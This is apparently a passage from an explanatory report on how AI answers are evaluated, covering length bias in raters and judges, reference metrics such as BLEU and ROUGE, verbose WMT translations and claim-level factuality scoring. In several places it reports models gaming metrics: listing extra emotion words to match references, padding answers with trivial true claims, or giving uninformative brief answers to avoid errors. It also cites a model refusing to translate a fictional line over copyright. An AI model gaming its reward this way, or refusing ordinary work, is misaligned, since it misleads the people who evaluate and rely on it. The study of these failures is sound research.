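| LLM judge, yes or no | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.13 |
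| LLM judge, 1 to 5 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Random forest | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.52 |

The first score turns each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compares the lists. The random forest is a statistical model trained to predict the human ratings from the other scores. It did best on UPHELD but poorly on two other collections of conversations, where its correlation with content ratings fell to 0.23 and 0.32, and with style ratings to 0.04 and 0.22.

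Subasic and colleagues conclude that LLM judges are weak evaluators of conversations like these, but the prompts they used may partly explain this result. One of the four had the judge decide whether a reply seemed natural and human, not whether it matched the reference. They also used different correlation measures for yes-or-no and numerical scores, so small differences in the table mean little. Reasonableness was hard to predict because nearly every reply got the top mark.

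### Longer replies in character

A persona usually constrains a reply less than a reference answer does, because many sentences can fit the same character. In *Spotting Out-of-Character Behavior*, Shin, Oh and colleagues (2025) tell a model to play a character, such as someone who is neither extroverted nor introverted. GPT-4o then scores each sentence of the reply separately, from 1 (very introverted) to 5 (very extroverted).

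Suppose one reply has four sentences that all score 3, and another has sentences that score 5, 5, 1 and 1. Both average 3, so a single overall score would make them seem equally in character. Shin and colleagues calculate three other figures.

Accuracy = number of sentences in the target range / number of sentences scored

The target range for this persona is roughly 2.3 to 3.7, so accuracy is 1 for the steady reply and 0 for the other.

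Internal consistency = 1 − 2 × standard deviation / (highest possible score − lowest possible score)

The standard deviation measures how far the scores spread around their average. It is 0 for the steady reply, which gives a consistency of 1. It is 2 for the other reply, which gives a consistency of 1 − 2 × 2/4 = 0.

Retest consistency = 2 × (1 − average distance / (highest possible score − lowest possible score)) − 1

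Retest consistency compares replies to the same prompt. The distance between two replies is the average amount the scores in one would have to move to match those in the other. Turning four 3s into 5, 5, 1 and 1 moves each score by 2 points, so the distance is 2 and retest consistency is 2 × (1 − 2/4) − 1 = 0, on a scale from −1 to 1.

People largely agreed with GPT-4o's scoring. Six annotators ranked 250 pairs of sentences by how strongly they expressed a trait, and the rank correlations with GPT-4o were between 0.67 and 0.76.

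Length had little effect in the study by Shin and colleagues, where most replies were 100 to 300 words long. Its correlations with accuracy and retest consistency were between −0.2 and 0.2. Internal consistency fell slightly as the number of sentences rose, with a correlation of −0.31, so length accounted for about a tenth of its variation. The scoring leaves out sentences that reveal nothing about personality, such as "What a whirlwind few weeks it's been!", so this kind of padding can't change the score, though a human reader might find that it dilutes the character.

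GPT-4o's replies averaged 5.5 sentences in interviews and 23.7 in social media posts, and its accuracy fell from 0.73 to 0.52. The much larger effect suggested by this comparison may be due to the task, because interview questions mention the trait directly, while the posts were on general topics.

*DynSess* (2026), a study of role-playing models, also plays down the effect of length. It reports that replies averaged 57 to 80 tokens per turn and concludes that length doesn't explain the differences in the models' scores. But the longest average, from the study's own model, is 40% above the shortest, a gap that could easily affect raters who like longer answers.

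These studies don't show whether human raters find longer replies more in character, because Shin and colleagues used GPT-4o for the scores and DynSess compared different models.

*When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) found that giving a model an expert persona made its answers longer, with more expert depth, but less clear and direct. Overall preference scores hardly changed, so they didn't reveal these changes.

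The extra depth includes both real content and invention. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared eight models on the same tasks with and without a persona. Personas increased expert depth in seven of them, by up to 20 points on a 100-point scale, and the gains remained after adjusting for length. In one example, a model playing a cardiologist wrote a better guideline for treating heart failure but included a made-up reference. That reference would pass a check for consistency with the persona but not a check for support in the prompt.

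Such inventions were only slightly more common with a persona. Six of the eight models did worse on this measure, but none by more than 2.5 points. Accuracy in following explicit instructions, such as a word limit or a ban on commas, fell more, by 17 to 30 points in every model.

### Confident wording

An assertive persona can also make errors harder to spot. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking and colleagues added hidden instructions to prompts for news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. One instruction was to be cautious and uncertain, as if the model didn't know the topic, and another was to be authoritative and persuasive. A third was to use simple words, as if writing for a child, and a fourth was to use technical language.

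Crowd workers marked errors in 1,500 outputs. The authors carefully checked a sample of 300 themselves to estimate the true error rate. The table gives the percentage of outputs with an error, excluding refusals. An output counted as inconsistent if it misrepresented something in the request, such as the article to be summarised.

| Instruction | Factual errors: crowd | Factual errors: authors | Inconsistencies: crowd | Inconsistencies: authors |
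|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1 | 12.5 | 8.5 | 14.6 |
| None | 4.3 | 20.3 | 5.0 | 15.2 |
| Assertive | 2.2 | 24.6 | 2.6 | 19.3 |

The crowd found the fewest errors in the assertive outputs (2.2%), where the authors found the most (24.6%). Technical language made no clear difference to the crowd's rate of factual errors, which was 4.4%, compared with 5.1% for simple language. The authors' percentages are rough because the 300 outputs covered five conditions, or about 60 each, and the authors knew what they were testing. Even so, the gap for assertive outputs is too large to dismiss, especially as the crowd workers had instructions to look facts up.

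Raters may overlook a confident guess about a user in the same way. "Your landlord has been ignoring you" is less consistent with the tenant's message than "it sounds as if your landlord has been ignoring you", but raters might object to it less often.

Raters also find it hard to judge different kinds of error separately. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed annotators an answer to a different prompt. The annotators rightly marked it as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions, even though neither depends on the prompt. A rater who finds the remark about the landlord presumptuous may likewise mark it as false.

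Assertive answers also got higher overall quality ratings, with a correlation of 0.68. Quality ratings rose with length too, until the answers became repetitive. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong, so some of the apparent effect of tone may be due to length.

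## When a preference for length is a bias

Raters may give long answers better marks than they deserve, but a long answer can also deserve its mark. A length effect is any dependence of judgements on length, and length bias is the part of it that doesn't reflect what the evaluator wants to measure. *Penalizing Length* (2025), a study of software that grades machine translations, expresses bias as a formula:

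bias at a given length = average score at that length − true quality

If a set of 300-word answers deserves 7 out of 10 on average but gets 8, the bias at that length is 1 point. Calculating this bias requires a measure of true quality that doesn't come from the scores being tested, and *Penalizing Length* takes it from detailed human assessments. A leaderboard usually has only votes, which can show that length affects the results but not how much of that effect is bias.

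### The argument for discounting length

Many evaluators adjust their scores for length anyway. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A benchmark should measure the quality of answers.
2. Length is not itself quality.
3. Votes depend on length.
4. So evaluators should remove that dependence.

In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) apply this reasoning to AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language model compares each tested model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. They ask how often the tested model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

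People may mean different things by the quality that a benchmark should measure. A public leaderboard might aim to measure user satisfaction, and a longer answer may be better for users who consistently prefer detail. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), a study of what people reward in AI answers, 24% of participants asked for a longer or more detailed answer at least once, and 7% asked for a shorter one. People who had asked for shorter answers in their other conversations gave length less weight in their ratings.

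If a hospital wants to choose a safe model, voters' preference for detail biases the comparison. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that the winning answers in clinical comparisons were systematically longer, and that higher preference scores went with worse marks on safety-critical criteria.

Repeating a sentence lengthens an answer without improving it, so length isn't the same as quality. But presentation is part of quality, and an explanation with an example may be easier to follow than a bare statement. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) proposes a way to remove length effects from reward models but acknowledges that human preferences may not be entirely independent of length.

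Examiners have the same dispute about essays, which Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues (2020) review in *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?* Some researchers regard the link between length and marks as a bias, while others reply that developing an argument takes a certain number of words. For someone writing in a foreign language, producing more text in 30 minutes may itself be a sign of skill.

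Votes tend to depend on length. For example, the raters in the study by Watts and colleagues leaned towards longer answers. But this preference is a bias only if votes depend on length for reasons unrelated to quality. Votes may well depend on how many examples an answer gives too, and although an example is not itself quality, nobody would want to remove the effect of good examples.

### Confounders and mediators

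A confounder is an outside factor that affects two things and so makes them look connected. Suppose model A mostly gets easy questions and model B mostly gets hard ones. A will win more votes even if the two models are equally good. Removing the effect of difficulty makes the comparison fairer.

A mediator is a step between a cause and its effect. Suppose model A has better information about housing disputes, so its answer includes advice to keep copies of every message. That advice makes the answer longer and wins the tenant's vote. The extra length is part of how the information reached the tenant. Removing the effect of length would take away some of A's credit for that information, even if the tenant cared only about the advice.

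Dubois and colleagues call length a "confounder" in places, but in their causal diagram they treat it as an "undesirable mediator". "Mediator" is the better term, because a confounder would have to affect which model wrote the answer, and length doesn't. Calling the mediator "undesirable" is a further assumption, because a regression can estimate how much of a model's advantage is associated with length but can't show whether that part of the advantage was undeserved.

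*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) reports an experiment with human participants that had this problem. Some participants got answers tailored to their background, which were longer because they included a sentence about that background and fuller bullet points. Controlling for length didn't help separate the effect of length from the effect of tailoring, because the tailoring had produced the extra words.

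### One correction for two kinds of extra text

Suppose raters make 100 comparisons between a longer and a shorter answer. In 50 of them, the extra text supplies a step the user needs, and the longer answer wins 45 times. In the other 50, the extra text is padding, and the longer answer wins 25 times. Overall, the longer answer wins 70% of the time.

An evaluator who sees only the total might conclude that being longer raises an answer's win rate by 20 percentage points, and subtract that amount from the longer answer's win rate in every case.

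| Extra text | Longer answer's wins | Win rate | After subtracting 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A needed step | 45 of 50 | 90% | 70% |
| Padding | 25 of 50 | 50% | 30% |
| Both together | 70 of 100 | 70% | 50% |

The correction makes the total look fair but gets both groups wrong. The answers with the needed step lose 20 percentage points they earned. The padded answers were already level with the shorter ones, so the raters weren't rewarding padding, but after the correction the padded answers clearly lose. One might want to penalise padding because it wastes readers' time, but that is a separate decision from removing a bias. Leaderboards usually correct odds instead of percentage points. Cancelling the longer answer's overall odds of 7 to 3 would give 79% for the answers with the needed step and 30% for the padded ones, so both groups would still be wrong.

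The correction can also change a ranking. Suppose one model wrote all the answers with the needed step, and a concise model with no length advantage wins 75% of its comparisons against the same opponents. The correction lowers the first model's win rate from 90% to 70%, which moves it below the concise model.

Correcting the two groups separately would avoid this, but someone would first have to decide which extra text was needed. That requires judging the content of the answers, which was the purpose of collecting the votes.

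### Why evaluators may discount length anyway

The best practical reason to discount length is that developers can exploit it. Dubois and colleagues told AlpacaEval's baseline model, a version of GPT-4, to answer "with as much detail as possible". Those answers won 64.3% of comparisons with the model's ordinary answers. When they told it to be as concise as possible while keeping all the necessary information, it won 22.9%. A developer could therefore gain many points by adding one sentence to the prompt.

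Some of that gain may have been deserved, since a request for detail can produce useful detail. But once developers tailor answers to the benchmark, more of the extra text is likely to be padding, and an average correction becomes more accurate. Suppose 90 of the 100 comparisons involve padding and the longer answer wins 63 of them, while in the other 10 the extra text is needed and the longer answer wins 9. The longer answer now wins 72% overall, so the correction subtracts 22 points. This lowers the padded answers' win rate from 70% to 48%, close to the 50% they deserve if padding adds nothing. The useful answers' win rate still drops from 90% to 68%, but only 10 comparisons are affected.

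Whether to discount length therefore depends partly on how much of the extra text is padding. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes one wants to compare models as if their answers were equally long. That assumption makes sense when two answers give the same advice in different words, but not when one is shorter because it left something out.

### What shorter answers lose and gain

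Cahyono (2026), in *Remembered as Brief*, tested what models leave out when they try to be brief. The benchmark has 100 everyday decisions on topics such as health, money and safety. Each has two or three critical items, which protect the user or could change the decision. Five models answered with and without a line in their memory about the user, such as "Prefers short, simple answers". Two other models checked the answers for missing items.

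That line made every model omit more. The share of answers missing at least one critical item rose from 16% to 64% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, whose median answer shrank from 482 words to 38, and from 4% to 14% for Claude Haiku 5.5. Between 78% and 96% of the incomplete answers did not indicate that anything was missing.

Most of this loss came with the shorter length. Across all five models, answers were 14 percentage points more likely to miss a critical item when a memory described the user as anxious or asked for brevity. At equal length, the difference was 3 points. Length is a mediator here, so a benchmark that adjusted for it could fail to penalise a model for leaving out a warning.

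The models cut the less important material first. With these memories, Gemini included 70% of critical items, down from 88%, and 23% of optional items, down from 45%. A better writer might have cut only optional items.

Cahyono argues that a short answer doesn't have to leave things out. In Cahyono's example, a user with an attached garage asks where to put a generator to keep it out of the rain. Without the preference for brevity, Gemini gave a 333-word answer that opened with a warning never to run the generator indoors or in the garage. With the preference, it gave a 23-word answer that said to keep the generator at least 20 feet from the house, doors and windows.

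The short answer is a weak example, though, because it never mentions carbon monoxide and it recommends a covered porch, which is normally attached to the house. The two judges also disagreed on whether it conveyed the warning about running a generator indoors. But Cahyono's point is sound, because the main warning fits in 19 words: "Outdoors, at least 20 feet from doors and windows, never in the garage: the exhaust contains deadly carbon monoxide."

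Cahyono didn't test human readers, and no subject experts checked the scenarios. When GPT-6 Luna played the user and made a plan from each answer, 20% of its plans were harmful or uninformed with neutral memory and 22% with the preference for brevity. This difference could be due to chance. A capable model can fill gaps in an answer from its own knowledge, but a worried homeowner may not be able to.

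Hakim's word limits, by contrast, made large models more accurate. With limits of 50 words for maths problems and 10 for reading questions, the large models' median output fell from 197 tokens to 78. The small models' accuracy fell by 3.1 percentage points. On the maths and science-knowledge tests, the large models had scored lower than the small ones without the limits, but scored higher with them.

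Those reversals rest on only 13 maths problems and 11 science problems. Hakim also chose large models especially prone to overthinking, and describes the overall narrowing of the gap as an upper bound. The word limits may also have changed how the models reasoned, so the improvement may not have come from cutting words alone.

The two studies are compatible because they measure different things. Hakim's problems had one correct answer, so extra text was useful only if it helped the model reach that answer. Cahyono's users needed several pieces of information, and each took some words to convey. Discounting length would do little harm on questions like Hakim's, but could hide serious omissions on questions like Cahyono's.

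Data from students also suggest that useful detail and length can have opposite effects. *Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026) found that, even adjusting for length, students showed better understanding after replies with concrete elaboration. Length itself was associated with worse understanding and more renewed confusion. Students who were already struggling may have received longer replies, so the length may not have caused the confusion.

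### Experiments that could settle a case

To test whether raters reward length itself, researchers have to change length without changing anything else that matters. Five study designs attempt this or something close to it.

| Design | What it holds constant | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Add padding | The useful content | Repetition may clarify the answer or annoy the reader |
| Cut text | The wording that remains | The cut may remove reasons or needed steps |
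| Rewrite to equal length | Length | The rewriter may also change the tone, errors or content |
| Match existing answers | Length, or a separate quality score | Few answers may match, or the quality score may itself depend on length |
| Assign length instructions at random | The model and the requests | The instruction may change the content too |

Adding padding is the most direct test of whether extra words win votes by themselves. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) ran this test on language models that try to persuade each other, replacing a model's reasoning with padding of exactly the same length, made of blank tokens, random tokens or a repeated conclusion. Human raters would notice random tokens at once, so an experiment with people needs natural padding, such as a summary that repeats the advice. Even that experiment would not show whether people give useful text the right amount of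 credit.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) showed participants a model's answers with or without an explanation. Participants rated answers with explanations more highly and relied on them more, whether the answers were right or wrong. When the answer was wrong, the explanation made participants less accurate. The longer explanations that Steyvers and colleagues tested likewise raised trust without helping people to spot errors. The extra text had a harmful effect in both experiments, but it included reasons, so length alone may not explain the effect.

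Rewriting can introduce changes that nobody asked for. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) measured how reward models respond to a feature by having GPT-4o rewrite texts to add or remove it. In one test, the feature was whether a film review began with a vowel, which shouldn't affect its score. The researchers had added typos to the reviews that began with a vowel. One of these reviews scored −7.6, and its rewrite, which began with a consonant, scored −5.6. Removing the vowel seemed to raise the score by 2 points, but GPT-4o had also corrected the typos.

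Their remedy is to rewrite the answer twice. They had GPT-4o rewrite the new version to begin with a vowel again, and this second rewrite also scored −5.6. Both rewrites are free of typos, so comparing them gives the correct effect of zero. When Reber and colleagues applied the method to leading reward models, length had a much smaller effect than a plain comparison of long and short answers had suggested. They conclude that the "length bias" of these models may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons.

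The method assumes that rewriting has the same side effects in both directions, which may not hold for length. A model may invent details when it lengthens an answer and drop a warning when it shortens one. Rewriting answers to equal length also can't be neutral if they differ in thoroughness. In the tenant example, cutting the thorough answer from 66 words to 27, the length of the concise one, would remove the steps that made it thorough.

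With matching, researchers compare existing answers of similar length, so they don't have to rewrite any. But a wordy model and a terse one may produce few pairs of similar length. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) makes the same objection to length-controlled win rates, which can be inaccurate for a model that never writes answers of comparable length. The few matching pairs may also be unusual, such as those containing the terse model's answers to its hardest questions.

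Fleckenstein and colleagues instead matched essays on quality. They gave 84 trainee teachers essays by secondary school students, chosen so that professional raters' scores were the same in every length group. The trainees gave length less weight than the professionals had. But in most studies professionals' scores have a correlation of about 0.5 to 0.7 with length, so the professionals may have given it too much weight. The experiment doesn't show which group was right.

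Researchers can easily assign length instructions at random, but these instructions rarely concern length alone. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024), the prompt for detailed answers includes the instruction "Cover all relevant aspects thoroughly", which concerns content as well as length. A developer can still use such an experiment to learn whether an instruction makes answers more popular. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) suggests stating the desired length in the user's request. This makes the expected length clear to both models and raters, which many ordinary requests do not.

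### Lawyers and reversed lengths

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a length instruction in an experiment with practising lawyers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote answers to 30 legal tasks at three quality levels, called excellent, good and intermediate. The lawyers chose the higher-level answer in 66.9% of comparisons. But that answer was almost always longer, so always picking the longer one would have matched the intended order 99.3% of the time.

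Yang and colleagues then reversed the lengths. They kept each excellent answer and had the model rewrite the weaker one to be longer by the same number of words, so a 600-word answer paired with a 1,000-word one would become about 1,400 words long. Twelve of the original lawyers judged 300 of these pairs, and the excellent answer's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

To estimate how much of the original advantage went with length, Yang and colleagues assumed that reversing the lengths changed nothing else:

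win rate before = 50 + Q + L

win rate after = 50 + Q − L

L is the advantage that goes with being longer, and Q is the rest. L is half the difference between the two win rates, or 13.3 percentage points, which leaves 7.0 for Q. Length accounts for about 66% of the excellent answers' original lead of 20.3 points. This estimate is rough because there were only 12 lawyers, and the interval runs from about 44% to 94%.

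The lawyers clearly responded to something that changed with length, but perhaps not to length itself. A model that has to write 1,400 words instead of 600 may well add useful analysis, so the new version may have been better. Yang and colleagues say their calculation can't separate length bias from such improvements. The lawyers had also judged the excellent answer before, which could have made the new one seem fresher.

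The test could also include a rewrite of the weaker answer at its original length, to show whether rewriting alone changed the votes. Other lawyers could list the relevant points in each version without seeing the rival answer. If the longer version won more votes but contained no more relevant points, length bias would be a much more likely explanation.

The tutoring study recommends experiments that vary length and concrete elaboration separately, and the tenant's answers show how this could work. Raters would compare the 27-word concise answer with the 66-word padded one, which gives the same advice, and the padded answer with the thorough one, which is the same length but adds steps. If the padded answer beat the concise one half the time and the thorough answer beat the padded one 80% of the time, raters would be rewarding the added steps, and a length correction would be a mistake.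 If the padded answer beat the concise one 70% of the time, there would be a good case for a correction. The experiment would need many different requests, because people may welcome a closing summary in a long legal memo but find it tiresome in a two-step answer about a broken heater.

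## Verbose answers under reference-based metrics

Reference-based metrics score an answer by comparing it with a human-written one, without using raters' judgements. The answer's length still affects the score, and the metric may penalise the longer answer that raters prefer.

Suppose the question is when the Eiffel Tower opened, and the reference answer is "1889". A model replies, "The Eiffel Tower, which still stands in Paris today, opened to visitors in 1889, during that year's great World's Fair." This 20-word reply is correct, but four common measures disagree about it:

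- Exact match is 1 if the answer is the same as the reference and 0 otherwise, so the reply gets 0.
- Recall, the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer, is 1.
- Precision is the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference, which is 1/20, or 0.05.
- F1 combines the last two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 0.1/1.05, or about 0.10.

When the reference is a single word, an n-word answer that contains it has an F1 of 2/(n + 1), whatever the other words are. "In 1889" scores 0.67. "1889 or 1887" scores 0.5, about five times as much as the full sentence, though it doesn't settle on a date.

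Recall alone, by contrast, is too lenient. A model could list every year from 1880 to 1899 and still have a recall of 1. Only one of the 20 years would be right, so the list's other three scores would also match those of the correct sentence.

Models can learn to exploit reference-based metrics by giving longer answers. *AffectGPT-RL* (2026) describes an emotion-recognition model that listed many emotion words because each extra word gave it another chance to match the reference. The remedy was a length penalty. One version falls from 1 to 1/2 when the output is twice as long as the reference, whether or not the extra words are appropriate.

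### BLEU and ROUGE

ROUGE began as a recall measure for summaries. ROUGE-1 counts the single words two texts share, ROUGE-2 counts the pairs of adjacent words they share, and ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words they share in the same order, allowing gaps. Many papers now report an F1 version, which, unlike recall, penalises extra words, so two ROUGE scores may treat length in opposite ways.

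BLEU, a translation metric, relies on precision. It calculates precision for runs of one, two, three and four words (p₁ to p₄), then combines them:

BLEU = brevity penalty × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

The brevity penalty is exp(1 − reference length / answer length) if the answer is shorter than the reference, and 1 otherwise. Without it, a system could score highly by writing only a few words that are likely to appear in the reference. Long answers need no separate penalty, because unmatched words already lower precision.

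Evaluators usually calculate BLEU over a whole test set, but a single answer shows the effect. Here are the scores for the answers to the tenant with the broken heating, using the 27-word concise answer as the reference and ignoring punctuation.

| Answer | Words | ROUGE-1 recall | Precision | F1 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First sentence of the concise answer | 15 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
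| Padded | 66 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| Thorough | 66 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| Interpretive | 66 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.40 |

The three long answers get identical scores because each contains the whole reference plus 39 other words. The metrics score those words the same way whether they are repetition, useful steps or guesses about the landlord. On F1 and BLEU, all three also score lower than an answer that leaves out the council.

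The scores depend heavily on how much the writer of the reference included. If the thorough answer were the reference, it would score 1 on BLEU and the concise answer would score 0.24.

### Verbose translations

The effect is easy to see in translation, where evaluators normally expect only one translation. Briakou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Implications of Verbose LLM Outputs*, studied eight language models' entries in the 2024 round of WMT, an annual translation contest. They counted an output as verbose if it refused to translate, offered several alternatives or added commentary. This is broader than the usual meaning, since a refusal can be short. Gemini 1.5 Pro labelled the outputs, and a manual check confirmed about 90% of those it flagged as verbose.

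Gemini 1.5 Pro was the most verbose model, followed by Mistral Large and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Llama 3 70B, Command R+ and Phi-3 Medium were verbose less often, and GPT-4 and Aya 23 were almost never verbose. Claude's verbose answers were mostly refusals, while Gemini and Mistral added alternatives or commentary slightly more often than they refused.

Models gave alternative translations and commentary mainly when a passage was short and lacked context. For "more miniature stuff", Gemini gave two German versions and explained that one was more colloquial. Models refused to translate for other reasons, such as web addresses, offensive language and possible copyright. Claude declined to translate a line of fictional dialogue because it might be copyrighted.

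Briakou and colleagues then recalculated the rankings without the passages that had made at least one model verbose, which were 5% to 13% of the total, depending on the language. On an automatic metric trained to imitate human ratings, the number of target languages in which Gemini was in the top group rose from two to six, out of eight. Rankings changed in every language except Chinese.

Human evaluation showed a similar pattern. Annotators marked errors in German and Spanish translations and gave worse errors more penalty points. The table gives the average penalty for five of the models, so lower is better.

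| Model | German, all passages | German, verbose passages excluded | Spanish, all passages | Spanish, verbose passages excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2.20 | 1.36 | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.28 | 1.56 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4 | 1.58 | 1.59 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Mistral Large | 1.93 | 1.82 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Command R+ | 2.01 | 2.02 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

In German, excluding the passages moved Gemini from behind GPT-4 to ahead of it, though the new difference wasn't statistically significant. The excluded passages were about 5% of the German total but, judging by the averages, accounted for roughly two-fifths of Gemini's penalty points. GPT-4's average hardly changed without them, so they weren't unusually hard to translate.

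Briakou and colleagues, who worked at Google, the maker of Gemini, call the penalties for verbose models unfair. That is reasonable for the two German versions of "more miniature stuff", either of which a reader could use, but much less so for refusals, which leave the reader with no translation. Excluding both kinds of answer removes deserved penalties along with undeserved ones, as well as any credit for models that simply translated the passage. It would be fairer to score the translation without any commentary and count an unjustified refusal as a failure.

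Prompting can prevent much of the extra text. Briakou and colleagues found that asking for "the translation and nothing else" worked quite well. *Yes-MT's Submission to the Low-Resource Indic Language Translation Shared Task* (2025) reports that about 66% of outputs had unnecessary text around the translation when the prompt contained no examples, compared with 0.18% when it contained ten.

In 2024, WMT prompted language models with three examples and one passage to translate. According to *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025), the organisers dropped the examples in 2025 and asked for translations of whole documents, going paragraph by paragraph when that failed. More context should reduce the need for commentary, but the Yes-MT result suggests that removing the examples could increase commentary.

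The 2025 automatic rankings were still unreliable for other reasons. In *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) report that the system Shy-hunyuan-MT came first on automatic scores in every language pair except one, but did considerably worse with human annotators. The preliminary report had warned that some developers optimise their systems for the metrics the contest uses.

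### The LAPDOG re-evaluation

Overlap metrics can also mislead when length isn't the problem. LAPDOG, a dialogue system from 2023, plays a persona and retrieves short stories to fill out the character. Its developers reported that it beat a baseline without the stories on F1, BLEU and ROUGE-L, but they had also used these metrics to train it.

Zhang and Traum (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Personalized Dialogue*, reproduced the gains but found that the original code dropped some lines of the conversation and assigned others to the wrong speaker. They retrained both systems on the full conversations. LAPDOG still had the higher F1 (18.06 against 17.23), but the baseline now scored higher on BLEU (8.03 against 6.56) and ROUGE-L (19.75 against 19.27).

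They then chose 20 conversations at random. Two people, one of them Traum, and two language models rated three replies to each conversation on a scale of 1 to 5, without knowing where each reply came from. The original human replies averaged 3.96, the baseline's 2.71 and LAPDOG's 2.43.

Twenty conversations are enough to show that the human replies were better, since that gap is more than a full point, but not to rank the two systems. The systems' ratings differed by only 0.28 points, which Zhang and Traum found was not statistically significant. If that difference had a standard deviation of 1 point across conversations, the margin of error would be about 0.44 points either way. The sample gives no sign that LAPDOG was better, but it can't rule out a small improvement.

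The human and LLM ratings had average correlations of 0.29 to 0.54 with each other, while the overlap metrics' correlations with those ratings ranged from −0.01 to 0.19. Zhang and Traum conclude that the language models, unlike the metrics, judged much as people did. These figures are also rough, because with 20 conversations, two unrelated measures would have a correlation above 0.44 or below −0.44 about 5% of the time. The metrics' low correlations still fit the weak link between word overlap and human ratings on UPHELD.

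An example from the paper shows the problem. When the reference is "Yes, I love going to Disney World every year," changing "Yes" to "No" makes the reply nonsensical, but it still scores 89 out of 100 on all three metrics. When the reference is "I enjoy visiting Disney World annually," the reply "Yeah, we go there every year — it's my favorite trip" scores 3 on BLEU and 0 on the other two.

### Checking one claim at a time

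Newer metrics for long answers check facts instead of matching words. A language model splits the answer into short claims, and another step looks for evidence for each one, often in Wikipedia or search results. Factual precision is the share of claims that the evidence supports. Rephrasing a fact no longer lowers the score, but precision alone gives a perfect score to an answer whose only claim is correct.

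A measure called F1@K therefore adds a form of recall. Evaluators choose a number K of supported claims that a good answer should contain:

recall at K = supported claims / K, up to a maximum of 1

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall at K / (precision + recall at K)

In an example from *FactReasoner* (2025), an answer has a precision of 0.43 and an F1@K of 0.57 with K set to 7, which corresponds to 6 supported claims out of 14. The table compares that answer with two hypothetical revisions.

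| Answer | Supported claims | Precision | Recall at 7 | F1@7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 of 14 | 0.43 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Cut to three safe claims | 3 of 3 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| Original plus eight trivial truths | 14 of 22 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.78 |

Padding the answer with trivial truths raises its score the most, though all eight false or unsupported claims remain. *VeriFact* (2025) also objects that a fixed K is not adjusted to the question. A request for a date needs fewer facts than a request for a biography. The paper's benchmark uses lists of reference facts instead.

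In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write biographies of 183 people at five requested lengths. Precision fell from about 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at about 500. For topics other than people, it fell less, from 98.1% to 96.9%.

The longer biography can still be more useful. If every 100 words contained ten claims, the short version would have about 9.5 correct claims and 0.5 wrong ones, and the long version about 45 correct and 5 wrong. The short version has higher precision, but a reader who wants a full account might accept the extra errors.

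Zhao and colleagues tested three explanations for the fall in precision. Putting an error into the first sentence of a biography barely changed precision in the rest, which is evidence against the explanation that early mistakes lead to later ones. A long preceding text did not seem to confuse the model either, since a 200-word section on someone's career was equally accurate after about 100 words or 400. The results better supported the third explanation, that the model runs out of facts it knows well. Precision was 2 to 3 percentage points higher when GPT-4o wrote 200 words on each of two topics than when it wrote 400 words on one.

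A model can make many more claims without covering many more of the reference facts. *Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) compared six models on questions that call for long answers. On one test, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made 8.1 claims for every reference fact and GPT-4o mini made 5.2. Gemini's recall was slightly higher (44.4% against 42.6%), but its precision was 10 points lower (28.6% against 38.6%).

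These precision figures are far below those of Zhao and colleagues, partly because the two studies checked claims differently. For biographies, Jafari and colleagues relied mainly on retrieved Wikipedia pages, and no model's precision exceeded 14.1%. Zhao and colleagues also searched Google for any claim that Wikipedia didn't support. A true but obscure detail can therefore count against an answer in the first study but for it in the second, which particularly affects long, detailed answers.

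### Training on precision or recall

Training a model on one of these metrics exposes the metric's weaknesses. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that models often learned to avoid errors by giving very brief or uninformative answers. Rewarding models for making more claims made them write more, but accuracy fell.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, warn of the same shortcut, but their own model learned a different one. Training on precision alone raised precision from 45.0% to 69.7% and the average number of supported claims from 23.5 to 30.0. Yet an LLM judge preferred the new answers to the original model's only 43.5% of the time. When the reward also included the amount of detail, both measures improved further, but the win rate fell to 36.9%.

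The model had added true statements that had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, a model with almost no information about the immigration lawyer Leon Wildes listed correct facts about immigration law. A reward that combined precision and relevance raised the win rate to 54.4%, with precision at 68.1%.

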